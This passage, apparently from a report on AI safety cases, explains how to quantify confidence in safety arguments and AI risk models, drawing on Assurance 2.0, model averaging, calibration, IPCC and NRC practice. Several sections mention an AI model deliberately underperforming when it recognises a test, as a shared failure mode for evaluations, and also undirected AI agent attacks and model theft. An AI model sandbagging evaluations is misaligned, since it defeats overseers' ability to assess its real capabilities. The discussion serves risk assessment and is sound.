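| Drawing out ability | The AI model hides its ability even when testers train it on the task | 19% |

The panel consisted of 50 copies of one small AI model, GPT-4o-mini, in different roles. Seven of its eight answers fall between 62% and 73%, so it hardly distinguished between very different problems. The figures are more useful as a sign that the template is unfinished than as measurements.

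### Two rules for combining confidence

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), ties confidence in an argument to the number and severity of the possible reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, that people have considered and dealt with. A safety case's writers first build a logically valid argument, and challengers then look for defeaters. An unresolved defeater leaves its claim unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. The writers may accept a remaining doubt only if they can show that its risk is small, and they estimate probabilities only after these steps.

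Barrett and colleagues expanded one small fragment of the template to see how the probabilities behave. Its conclusion is that the developer will detect any new type of attack and take the AI model offline within seven days. The developer has one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the AI model off. Each stage has some evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is sound and relevant. Another side-claim, that no time passes between the stages, brings the total to seven components. The confidence levels are hypothetical.

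| Part of the argument | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| The developer detects the attack within one day | 60% | 80% |
| It revises the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% |
| It takes the AI model offline within one day | 80% | 70% |
| No time passes between stages | – | 80% |

The *product rule* multiplies the seven figures, because the argument needs all of them to hold:

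*0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17*

So confidence in the conclusion is about 17%, although no single component is below 60%. This rule is exact if the components are independent.

The *sum of doubts* adds up the doubt in each component, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. The seven doubts are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.5. The argument fails if at least one component fails, and the chance of that can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Since 1.5 is more than 1, the rule guarantees only that confidence is at least zero. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both rules, but the sum of doubts gives a valid lower bound on confidence even if the components are dependent.

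Barrett and colleagues then asked how sure a reviewer would have to be of each component to be 95% sure of the conclusion. If confidence is the same in all seven, call it *p*:

- Under the product rule, *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* is 99.27%.
- Under the sum of doubts, 7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* is 99.29%.

Under both the product rule and the sum of doubts, each component needs about 99.3% confidence. The rules nearly agree because, when doubts are small, two components are rarely both wrong. At 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion would be only 70% under the product rule and 65% under the sum of doubts. A full safety case has many more components than this fragment, and with 50, each would need 99.9%.

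Barrett and colleagues think such levels are extremely hard to reach. In the third part of the fragment, for example, a reviewer has to be 99.3% sure that a company would switch off a profitable product within a day, which requires predicting what its executives would do under pressure. A successful drill is only weak evidence of how they would act.

Even 95% confidence in a safety argument may be too low. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula of the same form as the one from Ord and colleagues, but use confidence in the safety argument instead of the chance that a risk model is adequate. In the cyberattack example, the AI model passed only if the chance of inadequacy was below about 4.5%. Since 95% confidence in the argument leaves 5% doubt, the AI model would narrowly fail.

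Both rules also penalise thoroughness. Stating a hidden assumption, such as the one about delays between stages, adds a component and so lowers the calculated confidence, even though it makes the argument easier to check. A developer required to reach a set figure could do so by leaving assumptions out. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier remedy was to let assessors adjust the figures by hand to reward careful work, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

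### Uses for a number that nobody should take literally

Barrett and colleagues conclude that confidence in a finished version of the cyber safety case could easily be near zero under these rules. Such a figure would not help a regulator decide whether to allow a release, or help a developer judge when it had done enough work. Barrett and colleagues still consider the calculation useful for comparing versions of an argument.

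For instance, the fragment has two open defeaters. Past attackers have used new methods for weeks before anyone noticed, which undermines the claim about detection. Companies have also ignored shutdown procedures under commercial pressure, which undermines the claim about shutdown. If answering the first defeater raised confidence in the detection evidence from 60% to 85%, overall confidence would rise from 17% to 25%. If answering the second raised confidence in the shutdown evidence from 80% to 90%, overall confidence would rise from 17% to 20%. The developer would therefore do better to work on detection, and that ranking can hold even when the inputs are considerably wrong.

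Much of the benefit of giving a figure for each step comes from first having to say exactly what the step is and what it depends on. Barrett and colleagues recommend that challengers from outside the company search for defeaters, because a developer building a case for its own product has a motive to find it safe. They think a detailed shared understanding between developer and regulator may be a more realistic goal than a trustworthy number.

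They also suggest including a probability in the claim. Instead of arguing that the AI model poses no unacceptable risk, a developer could argue that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is at most 1 in 1,000. This weaker claim is easier to support, and a regulator can compare it directly with a risk tolerance. But the developer would then need a risk model to back up the 1 in 1,000, and any doubt about that risk model would carry over to the safety case.

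Novel attacks are harder to deal with. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from every remaining doubt. Here the doubt is whether monitoring would catch a kind of attack nobody has seen, so there is little basis for estimating how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do. This is completeness uncertainty again, and breaking the argument into smaller steps does not reduce it. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, meaning protection that limits the damage whatever form an attack takes.

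### Two arguments that share an assumption

Confidence in a conclusion falls with each uncertain step it depends on, but separate arguments for the same conclusion can raise it. Suppose the developer in the cyberattack example offers two arguments that its AI model gives attackers little help. One rests on hacking exercises that the model attempted alone, and the other on a trial in which volunteers attempted similar exercises with the model's help. A reviewer has 10% doubt about each argument.

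If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But both assume that the AI model shows its full ability in tests. An AI model that recognised tests and held back would do badly in the exercises and give the volunteers poor help, so both arguments would fail together.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false. That accounts for half of the doubt about each argument. The other half comes from faults specific to that argument, such as badly chosen exercises or unmotivated volunteers. For the total to be 10%, each argument must have about a 1 in 19 chance of failing when the shared assumption is true (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/19 = 0.1). The chance that both fail is then:

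*0.05 + 0.95 × (1/19)² ≈ 0.053*

The joint doubt is about 5.3% instead of 1%, although the reviewer's doubt about each argument is unchanged. If the regulator uses the joint doubt as the chance of inadequacy and keeps the 4.5% limit, the AI model passes when the arguments are independent and fails when they share the assumption.

A third argument of the same kind would barely help, because the joint doubt can't fall below 5% while all the arguments depend on the same assumption. Halving the chance that the assumption is false would bring the joint doubt down to about 2.8%. The developer should therefore look for evidence about the assumption itself. Goemans and colleagues suggest training the AI model directly on examples of the task, since this would probably make it hard for the model to keep hiding an ability. They accept that this can also fail, for example if the training examples are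 poor.

Reviewers can look for shared assumptions by writing an assumption register for each argument and marking the entries that appear in both. Numerical risk models can also share errors, which creates the same problem. If reviewers cannot tell how two arguments are linked, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying the possible links to see whether the choice between them matters. With 10% doubt about each argument, the joint doubt is at most 10%, which occurs when both arguments always fail together.

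Bloomfield and Rushby's way of allowing for imperfect independence is too harsh. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim about some software, and an automated analysis of its code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the 5% and 10% doubts multiply to 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. They then suppose that an assessor is only 90% sure that the two methods are different enough, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get about 89.6%. Adding supporting evidence has therefore lowered confidence below the 95% from testing alone. But even if the methods overlap completely, testing still gives 95%. Averaging the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

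### Counterexamples to confidence numbers

Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. The most thorough criticism comes from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They examined 12 published techniques, altering the inputs to the inventors' worked examples to see whether the results still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for the test.

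In one of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, a system has 21 hazards and good evidence that engineers have dealt with each. They then replaced the good evidence for one hazard with strong evidence that the engineers had *not* dealt with it. The overall safety score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the other 20 hazards outweighed that one. When they relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08.

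A different technique hardly responded to doubts about completeness. With 85% confidence that a list of hazards was complete, it gave 89% confidence that the system was safe. Cutting confidence in the list to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only to 86%. A technique with this fault would be especially misleading for AI, where missing pathways are among the biggest worries.

Graydon and Holloway object more broadly that the inventors were responsible for showing that their techniques work and had not done so. Nearly all of them offered only an example with a plausible answer. The only other evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, and neither showed that the numbers were right. A precise figure can also lead people to overlook a failed test that they ought to investigate.

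Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these failures come from using a number where logic is needed. In Assurance 2.0, assessors calculate confidence only after they have judged the argument sound and resolved the defeaters. They would therefore have rejected both the case with the uncontrolled hazard and the hazard list that was almost certainly incomplete before calculating anything. For less extreme doubts about the list, Bloomfield and Rushby's method gives more sensible answers than the one Graydon and Holloway criticised. Confidence in safety is 76.5% if confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% if it is 99.9%.

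They also no longer recommend general use of either rule that Barrett and colleagues tested, because both give very low figures for large arguments and take little account of how an argument is built. Assessors should instead choose a calculation that fits how the parts relate. For the seven-day fragment, they still think multiplication is right, since each stage begins only when the one before has succeeded. Elsewhere the choice matters a great deal, as their example of three parts with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80% shows.

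| How the parts support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and their links are unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers an equal share of the possible problems | Average the confidences | 85% |
| Each is an independent argument for the whole conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

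The same three inputs can therefore give anything from 55% to 99.7%. A reviewer who sees only the final figure cannot tell how it was calculated, and a developer that wanted a high figure would have a reason to describe its arguments as independent.

The reply answers the extreme counterexamples well, but it relies on assessors to notice weak claims during the logical review. They would surely stop at a claim with 0.1% confidence. It is less clear what they would do at 70%, since Barrett and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 sets no general threshold for strong enough evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby also have not supplied the main thing Graydon and Holloway asked for, evidence that the numbers can be trusted in practice. Graydon and Holloway proposed checking whether different analysts get similar figures from the same argument, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents.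 A regulator could run the first check now by giving one AI safety case to two separate teams. The second requires a long record of accidents, which does not exist for AI disasters.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat logic and defeaters as the main tests of a safety case, and a number for overall confidence as an extra tool. By that standard, the cyber template is not ready for a number, because all eight of its defeaters are still open. A regulator who received a safety case in that state would learn more by asking how the developer had answered each defeater than by asking for overall confidence.

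## Comparing several risk models and allowing for what they all miss

A regulator who doubts a developer's risk model can ask a second team to build another for the same question. Suppose that in the cyberattack example the developer's answer is 1 in 10,000 a year and the second team's is 1 in 100. At least one of the models is badly wrong. The teams can then swap assumptions one at a time until they find the one that causes the gap, such as one about whether success at one step of an attack makes success at the next more likely.

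Agreement is harder to interpret, because both teams could have made the same mistake. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that both risk models are inadequate and an 80% chance that both are adequate. Two adequate models would give similar answers perhaps 90% of the time. If the teams worked separately from different evidence, two inadequate models might give similar answers only 10% of the time, and agreement would lower the chance that both are inadequate from 20% to about 3%. If both teams relied on the same faulty evidence, two inadequate models might agree 80% of the time, and agreement would lower that chance only to 18%.

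### Why AI risk may need several risk models

Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop were beginning to agree that the field should expect to need several risk models. One reason is that different questions call for different designs. A risk model for checking whether an AI system has crossed a threshold should be clearest near that threshold, while one for choosing between protective measures has to show how each measure interrupts an attack.

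The other reason to compare risk models is to see which conclusions depend on the analysts' modeling choices. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on rankings may matter more for decisions than accuracy about totals. For example, one risk model might put the expected losses from ransomware at $20 million a year and another at $300 million. If both show that stronger login checks would prevent more of the loss than faster software updates, a company knows to buy the login checks first.

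A ranking does not help a regulator decide whether a risk is within the tolerance, since one of the two totals could be above it and the other below. Jackson and colleagues accept that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher estimates may be good enough for setting priorities.

AI risk models also share much of their evidence. They tend to draw on the same few benchmarks, the same catalogue of attack steps and a small pool of experts, and sometimes on AI models standing in for experts. The field is small enough that people behind both leading proposals wrote the workshop report together. Modellers can make the same mistake even without sharing data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between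 event probabilities, so two groups of modellers could both miss the skilled-team case.

Shared errors greatly reduce the value of extra risk models. If nine equally good estimates have unrelated errors, their average has one-third the typical error of a single estimate. If half of the error variance is common to all nine, averaging reduces the typical error by only about a quarter, which makes the result less accurate than the average of two unrelated estimates. The spread between the nine estimates does not reflect the error they share, so they look more reliable than they are.

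Jackson and colleagues also raise the possibility of building risk models from standard parts, such as agreed lists of attack steps. This would save work and make results easier to compare, but a fault in a standard part would affect every risk model that used it. A regulator who commissions a second risk model as a check would learn more from a team that uses different tests, records and experts, just as a second argument in a safety case adds little if it shares an assumption with the first.

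### Averaging risk models, with room for "none of these"

When risk models disagree, a regulator can combine their answers instead of choosing one. Bayesian model averaging multiplies each answer by the probability that its risk model is the right one, then adds the results. With three risk models, M₁, M₂ and M₃, the formula is:

*P(X) = P(X | M₁) × P(M₁) + P(X | M₂) × P(M₂) + P(X | M₃) × P(M₃)*

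The three weights, P(M₁), P(M₂) and P(M₃), add up to 1. When new evidence arrives, analysts update the weights by Bayes' rule. They multiply each weight by the probability its risk model assigned to what happened, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose three teams have modelled the cyberattack. The developer's team treats the three steps as independent. A second team thinks that success at each step triples the chance of success at the next, so the chances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.03. A third team thinks that one skilled group gets through the first two steps every time. The regulator first gives the three models equal weight, then checks three years of complete records, in which no attackers reached the systems that matter.

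| Risk model | Yearly probability of harm | Chance of three years without such a case | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 33% | 62% |
| Partly linked steps | 9 in 10,000 | 41% | 33% | 34% |
| Skilled team | 1 in 100 | 5% | 33% | 4% |
| Weighted average | | | 3.7 in 1,000 | 0.8 in 1,000 |

The records bring the average below the tolerance of 1 in 1,000, so the AI model now passes. The skilled-team risk model has only 4% of the weight but still accounts for more than half of the average, so a regulator who dropped it as unlikely would report less than half the risk.

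The weights have to add up to 1, so the calculation assumes that one of the three risk models is adequate. In this example, none of them includes AI agents that attack without anyone directing them. More evidence of the same kind would make this problem worse. After 20 years without a case, the developer's risk model would have 98% of the weight, but those records would have tested it only against two other models that also leave out such agents.

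The remedy is to reserve some weight for "none of these". The regulator earlier gave a 2% chance to a missing pathway that would make the yearly probability of harm 6%. Reserving that 2% and sharing the other 98% among the three risk models gives:

*0.98 × 0.00078 + 0.02 × 0.06 ≈ 0.002*

The AI model fails again because its estimated risk is twice the tolerance. It would pass only if the reserved weight were below about 0.4%. Ord and colleagues apply the same correction to a single risk model, but here the chance of inadequacy refers to the whole set of models.

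Bayes' rule cannot update the reserved weight without a further assumption, because "none of these" makes no specific prediction. If the regulator assumes that attacks by AI agents would leave these records unchanged, the missing-pathway case predicts the records exactly as well as the developer's risk model does. Three years without a case would then *raise* the reserved weight from 2% to almost 4%, because the records count against the two risk models with linked steps and anything that predicted them better gains weight.

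Jackson and colleagues recommend averaging partly because it has worked well in weather forecasting, where it has produced better-calibrated probabilities than an unweighted collection of forecasts. Weather forecasters can correct their weights thousands of times because they see the outcome within days. Nobody can do that for a billion-dollar attack, so the starting weights and the reserved weight remain largely matters of judgement.

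### Learning a correction from outcomes

The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a different remedy in 2001. Instead of averaging rival models, they estimated how far a single computer model departs from reality and added the difference to its output. In simplified form:

*observed result = output with the best input values + discrepancy + measurement error*

The discrepancy is the systematic error that remains even with the best possible inputs. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) reports that Kennedy and O'Hagan expect it to be nonzero because every computer model rests on simplifications that do not match reality exactly. The discrepancy can vary with conditions, so they describe it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. As *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025)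 explains, this lets analysts state in advance how large and how smooth they expect the error to be. Analysts then estimate the inputs and the discrepancy together from data.

An example shows why this is difficult. The risk model in the cyberattack example implies one break-in a year (10 attempts × 0.1). Suppose the records show three. The chance of getting in might really be 0.3, which would be an error in an input. Or it might be 0.1, as stated, with attackers also getting in twice a year by a route that the risk model leaves out, which would be a discrepancy. Both explanations fit the records. But if a new AI model doubles the chance of getting in by the known route, the first implies six break-ins a year and the second implies four.

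Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, note that this calibration method can give unreasonable values for the inputs while still predicting the real system fairly well. In the invented case, both explanations correctly predict three break-ins a year as long as nothing changes. Measuring more than one kind of result helps, so a regulator could also require companies to report how attackers got in. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) cites earlier work showing that good prior information about the discrepancy is crucial and may be hard to get from experts.

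For a catastrophe that has never happened, the analysts have only that prior information. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) describes calibration as running the computer model at several input values and collecting observations of the real system. There are no such observations for the last step of the cyberattack or for losses above $1 billion, so the estimated discrepancy would repeat what the analysts had assumed. Break-in records could correct the first step, but if the model turned out to be wrong by a factor of three there, the analysts still would not know how wrong it was at the last step. The method is therefore useful for the common early stages of an attack but of little use for the final probability.

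### The worst case within a set distance

Analysts can also consider every probability distribution that is close enough to the risk model's own and report the worst result among them. This requires no rival risk models or outcome data. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed the idea for economic policy in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001), and Paul Glasserman and Xingbo Xu applied it to financial risk in 2014. *Non-Parametric Robust Model Risk Measurement with Path-Dependent Loss Functions* (2019) explains that Glasserman and Xu measure distance by relative entropy, set a limit on it and solve for the worst case within that limit.

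Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the risk model gives the possible outcomes probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, and an alternative gives them *q₁*, *q₂* and so on, then:

*relative entropy = q₁ × ln(q₁/p₁) + q₂ × ln(q₂/p₂) + …*

The distance is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A coin that lands heads 57% of the time is about 0.01 away from a fair coin. The radius is the largest distance the analysts allow.

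In the cyberattack example there are two outcomes in a year, harm or no harm, and the risk model gives harm a probability *p* of 0.0001. An alternative that gives it a probability *q* is at this distance:

*q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))*

With *q* at 0.0038, the result is about 0.01. A radius of that size, which would turn a fair coin into one that lands heads 57% of the time, raises the yearly probability of harm 38-fold. A radius of about 0.0014, which would move the coin only to about 53%, is enough to raise the probability of harm to the tolerance.

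| Radius | Worst-case probability of harm per year | Same value as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0014 | 1 in 1,000 | The regulator's tolerance |
| 0.0044 | 2.1 in 1,000 | The estimate corrected for a 10% chance of inadequacy |
| 0.01 | 3.8 in 1,000 | – |
| 0.036 | 1 in 100 | The skilled-team case |

*Risk measures under model uncertainty* (2022) notes that the worst-case approach is meant to cover all the possibilities in the set, not to account for how probable each one is, so the worst case is not an estimate of the risk. Analysts can also calculate the best case by reversing the sign of one parameter in the same equations, according to *Model risk in mean-variance portfolio selection* (2019). In the cyberattack example, the best case is zero for every radius in the table, so at a radius of 0.01 the risk could be anything from zero to almost four times the tolerance.

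With only two outcomes, each radius corresponds to exactly one worst-case probability, so a regulator who picks the radius in effect picks that probability. One way to justify a radius would be to check which alternatives the records can rule out, but records of the harm itself rule out very little. Forty years without a billion-dollar attack would be only about 4% more likely if the yearly probability were 1 in 10,000 than if it were 1 in 1,000, so such a record could not justify a radius below 0.0014.

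A regulator could instead set the radius to the distance between the developer's risk model and a specific rival that reviewers take seriously, but the resulting worst case depends on how much detail the reviewers compare. If they compare only whether harm occurs, the skilled-team case is 0.036 away, and the worst case within that radius is a yearly probability of 1%. If they also compare how far each of the year's ten attempts gets, the distance rises to about 2.4, because the two risk models differ much more on that, and the worst case rises to about 33%.

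More detail causes a second problem. If the risk model gives an outcome zero probability and an alternative gives it a positive probability, the relative entropy is infinite. So if a detailed risk model rules out undirected attacks by AI agents, no finite radius will include an alternative that allows them. Comparing only harm with no harm avoids this because it counts harm from any source, but it doesn't show where the harm might come from.

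In finance, analysts can sometimes measure the radius from uncertainty about the underlying process, such as a price. *Non-Parametric Robust Model Risk Measurement with Path-Dependent Loss Functions* offers a way to do this. AI catastrophes have no comparable process with a long record, so any radius for them is a judgement.

When analysts know which part of a risk model they doubt, they can avoid using a radius. *Simulation Methods for Robust Risk Assessment and the Distorted Mix Approach* (2020) looks for the worst case when the links between factors are uncertain. In the cyberattack example, analysts would keep the chances of the three steps at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01 and allow any link between the steps. Attackers cannot get through all three steps more often than they get through the hardest one, so the chance that an attempt succeeds is at most 0.01. The yearly probability of harm is then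 at most 1 in 100, the same as in the skilled-team case. This bound is easier to defend than one based on a radius because it follows from a stated doubt. It still relies on the three probabilities being correct and leaves out any pathway missing from the model.

### How climate scientists widened their ranges

Climate scientists have compared dozens of models for decades, and they still rely partly on judgement to allow for what the models miss. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses their work, at first had a practical reason for averaging models. Its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) said that averages across structurally different models agreed better with large-scale observations because the models' individual biases tended to cancel.

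That argument does not cover biases that all the models share. In its fifth report, in 2013, the IPCC explicitly allowed for uncertainty outside the models. *Future Global Climate* (Lee, Marotzke and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the sixth report, describes the method. For most quantities, the IPCC took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the models' results, which contains 90% of them, and treated it as the range from the 17th to the 83rd percentile of what might really happen. The IPCC calls such a range "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%.

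Erica Thompson of the London School of Economics gives an example from a moderate emissions scenario. The models' 5–95% range for warming by the end of the century was 1.1 to 2.6°C, but the IPCC called this range only "likely", meaning at least 66% probable. That raised the chance of an outcome outside the range from 10% to as much as 34%. If the outcome has a 90% chance of falling within the range when the models are adequate, a 34% chance of falling outside it implies at least a 27% chance that the models are inadequate. For a bell-shaped distribution, the increase from 10% to 34% is equivalent to making the margin of error about 1.7 times as wide.

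The sixth report kept this as its default. For example, its "likely" range for the increase in rainfall over land in the highest-emissions scenario, 0.9 to 12.9%, is the models' 5–95% range. But for global temperature, Lee and colleagues had enough other evidence to replace the general allowance. They combined three studies that had adjusted the models' projections to fit past warming, then gave equal weight to a simpler model based on separate evidence about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

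| Warming by 2081–2100, highest-emissions scenario | Range | Probability that the IPCC gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 report | 2.6–4.8°C | "Likely" (66%) |
| 2021 report, models alone | 2.7–5.7°C | – |
| 2021 report, with other evidence | 2.4–4.8°C | "Very likely" (90%) |

The two reports use slightly different scenarios and starting periods, but their final ranges are almost the same. The IPCC raised the probability because of evidence from outside the models. RealClimate (2021), a blog on climate science, points out that the IPCC kept the models that warm unusually fast. It gave them less weight in the temperature projections but still used them for maps of what the world would look like at a given level of warming. The 2021 method is the latest the IPCC has published, since the next full assessment is still under way and the IPCC expects to release its final synthesis by late 2029.

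Lee and colleagues also discuss climate models that share an ocean or atmosphere component. When researchers gave less weight to these models, the projected global temperature changed by much less than 0.1°C, but the apparent agreement about changes in El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific, changed substantially. The effect of shared components therefore depends on the question. A regulator could run a similar check on AI risk models by leaving out all but one of those that use a given benchmark.

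Choosing models by their past performance has also misled climate scientists. The 2013 report selected the models that seemed best at reproducing Arctic sea ice, but later work found that natural fluctuations had distorted the selection. Lee and colleagues conclude that no universal, robust method exists for weighting climate models and that expert judgement must play a part. Climate science is thus a less encouraging precedent for averaging AI risk models than weather forecasting is.

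Judgement can also be too reassuring. The 2013 report lowered its projection of warming over the following two decades, and the 2021 report raised it again by about the same amount. Temperatures from 2016 to 2021 were in the warmer half of the 2013 report's "likely" range, according to Climate Lab Book, another climate science blog. Some participants in the AI workshop liked the idea of a body modelled on the IPCC that would compare independently built risk models. They also noted that governments had pressed the IPCC to be conservative, and expected AI developers to have strong reasons to press the new body in the same way.

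A regulator could copy the IPCC's rule as a starting point. In the cyberattack example, the developer's margin is a factor of three. Making it 1.7 times as wide on a logarithmic scale raises the chance that the true probability is above the tolerance from about 2% to about 11%. The figure of 1.7 comes from climate models, which rest on well-tested physics and more than a century of temperature records, so it is probably too small for AI.

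## Testing untested assumptions with scenarios and stress tests

Widening a range by a fixed factor, as the IPCC does, allows for error in general but doesn't show which assumption might cause it. Analysts can find out by changing specific assumptions and recalculating. The table shows five ways to do this in the cyberattack example, where the conditional estimate is 1 in 10,000 a year and the tolerance is 1 in 1,000.

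| Method | What the analyst changes | What comes out | In the cyberattack example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | One or more inputs or assumptions | How far the result moves | Doubling the attempts gives 2 in 10,000 |
| Scenario analysis | Several assumptions that would change together in one plausible story | The result in that story | A new AI tool doubles both the attempts and the chance of getting in, which gives 4 in 10,000 |
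| Bounding analysis | A doubtful item, set to its worst credible value | A ceiling on the result | If attackers who reach the key systems always shut them down, the result is 1 in 100 |
| Stress test | The conditions, to a severe but possible set | Whether the result stays within the tolerance | If the three steps have chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, the result is 5 in 1,000 and the AI model fails |
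| Reverse stress test | Whatever has to change to produce an unacceptable result | The smallest changes that do so | Ten times as many attempts gives 1 in 1,000 |

The stress test in the table treats the steps of an attack as linked rather than independent. It gives attackers who get into a network a 50% chance of reaching critical systems, and those who reach them a 10% chance of shutting them down. The resulting estimate is fifty times the developer's, even though the number of attempts and the damage per attack stay the same.

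All five methods use the same arithmetic but differ in who has to choose what. In a stress test, somebody decides how severe the conditions should be, and a developer testing its own product has a reason to choose mild ones. A reverse stress test avoids that choice because the tolerance fixes the end point, but somebody still has to judge whether the changes it finds could happen.

### The seven stages of the nuclear procedure

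The NRC has a written procedure for this work, in the guidance by Drouin and colleagues that engineers know by its number, NUREG-1855. It applies when a plant operator asks for permission to change something. One hypothetical request is to let a cooling system stay out of service for seven days instead of three, so that staff can maintain it while the reactor runs. The procedure has seven stages:

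- **Stage A:** The operator and the NRC check that the procedure suits the request.
- **Stage B:** The operator checks whether its risk assessment covers everything that the change could affect.
- **Stage C:** The operator works out whether anything missing from the assessment matters to the decision.
- **Stage D:** The operator carries doubt about the input values through the calculation.
- **Stage E:** The operator looks for model uncertainties that could push the result past the acceptance guideline, which plays the part of the tolerance.
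- **Stage F:** The operator deals with any problems by narrowing the request, improving the assessment, adding protections or promising to monitor performance.
- **Stage G:** NRC staff review all of this, and expect more justification the closer the result is to the guideline.

Operators move back and forth between the stages. If they narrow the request, for instance, they return to Stage B.

Stage D includes a check for estimates that rest on the same data, which AI risk models also need. Suppose an accident requires two valves to fail, and the operator estimates both failure rates from the same data. If the data understate one rate, they understate the other as well. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, allowing for this raises the average chance that both valves fail from 2.3 to 6 in a million. An AI risk model has the same problem if it estimates two steps of an attack from one benchmark.

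### Stage C: putting a limit on what is missing

Operators can justify leaving some hazards out of a risk assessment without calculating the risk. A plant in the middle of a desert, for example, doesn't need to consider avalanches. But Drouin and colleagues do not let operators drop a hazard just because the plant's design meets the rules for it, since a proper calculation might still show a risk too large to ignore. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not leave out theft of its model just because the developer follows a recognised security standard.

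For other missing items, operators use calculations, starting with the most pessimistic method and moving to less pessimistic ones only if needed. A *bounding* analysis assumes the highest credible frequency and the worst credible outcome. In a fire analysis, the operator might assume that every fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that nothing puts the fire out. A *conservative* analysis combines pessimistic and realistic assumptions. It might use a high probability of human error, where a bounding analysis would assume that staff always make the error. A *realistic but limited* analysis covers the item in more detail, and the operator drops parts of it one by one.

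The operator may leave out any event that could start an accident if it happens less than once in 100 million years. Each accident sequence that the operator drops should contribute less than 1% of the core damage frequency for its type of hazard, and all the dropped sequences together should contribute less than 5%. Without the 5% limit, an analyst could divide a serious accident into many variants that each fall below 1% and drop them all.

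The developer in the cyberattack example could try this on the first of its two missing pathways, in which thieves copy the AI model and remove its safeguards. Suppose security experts put the chance of such a theft at no more than 2% a year.

| Type of analysis | What it assumes after a theft | Yearly probability of harm from theft |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding | A billion-dollar attack is certain | 2 in 100 |
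| Conservative | The thieves make ten attempts a year, of which one in ten succeeds, and one success in ten costs over $1 billion | 2 in 1,000 |
| Realistic but limited | The same, but nine thieves in ten want the AI model only for spying | 2 in 10,000 |

The first two results are above the tolerance. The third is below it, even after adding the original 1 in 10,000, so the AI model would still pass. But the developer can't leave this pathway out of the total. Under the nuclear 5% limit, everything left out should add up to less than 1 in 200,000 a year, and this pathway alone is forty times that. Including it brings the total to 3 in 10,000. Each reduction also depends on an extra claim, and the last one, about what thieves want, would be hard for a reviewer to check.

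A ceiling holds only if the analysts have covered the full range of cases. Drouin and colleagues give the example of an operator who studies only pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches wide. That is not a bounding analysis, because a smaller or larger break could be worse. A ceiling can also fail when conditions change. An operator may have ignored objects thrown by tornadoes because barriers protect the plant, but that reasoning no longer applies when workers have moved a barrier. An AI developer that relies on strict access controls would have the same problem if it relaxed them for one trusted customer.

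Experts can also misjudge the worst credible case. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) describes how concentrated boric acid badly damaged the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant. At some plants, engineers had found acid leaks but greatly underestimated how fast the acid would eat through steel, because they misjudged the leak or the conditions around it.

Stage C does not work at all for the second missing pathway, AI agents that attack without anyone directing them, because nobody can defend an upper limit below 100% on how often this might happen. Jackson and colleagues think this style of analysis needs major changes to suit language models, since their reasoning is opaque and they can fail in ways that hide the error.

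In that situation, Drouin and colleagues allow the operator to narrow the request. For example, if an assessment doesn't cover fires, the operator can limit the change to equipment that plays no part in fighting them. The AI developer could similarly release its AI model without the tools that let it act on outside systems. This would greatly reduce the risk from this pathway but not eliminate it, because customers could build such tools themselves. To guard against omissions nobody has thought of, the NRC backs up its safety margins with several independent layers of protection and with monitoring.

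### Stage E: finding the assumptions that could change the decision

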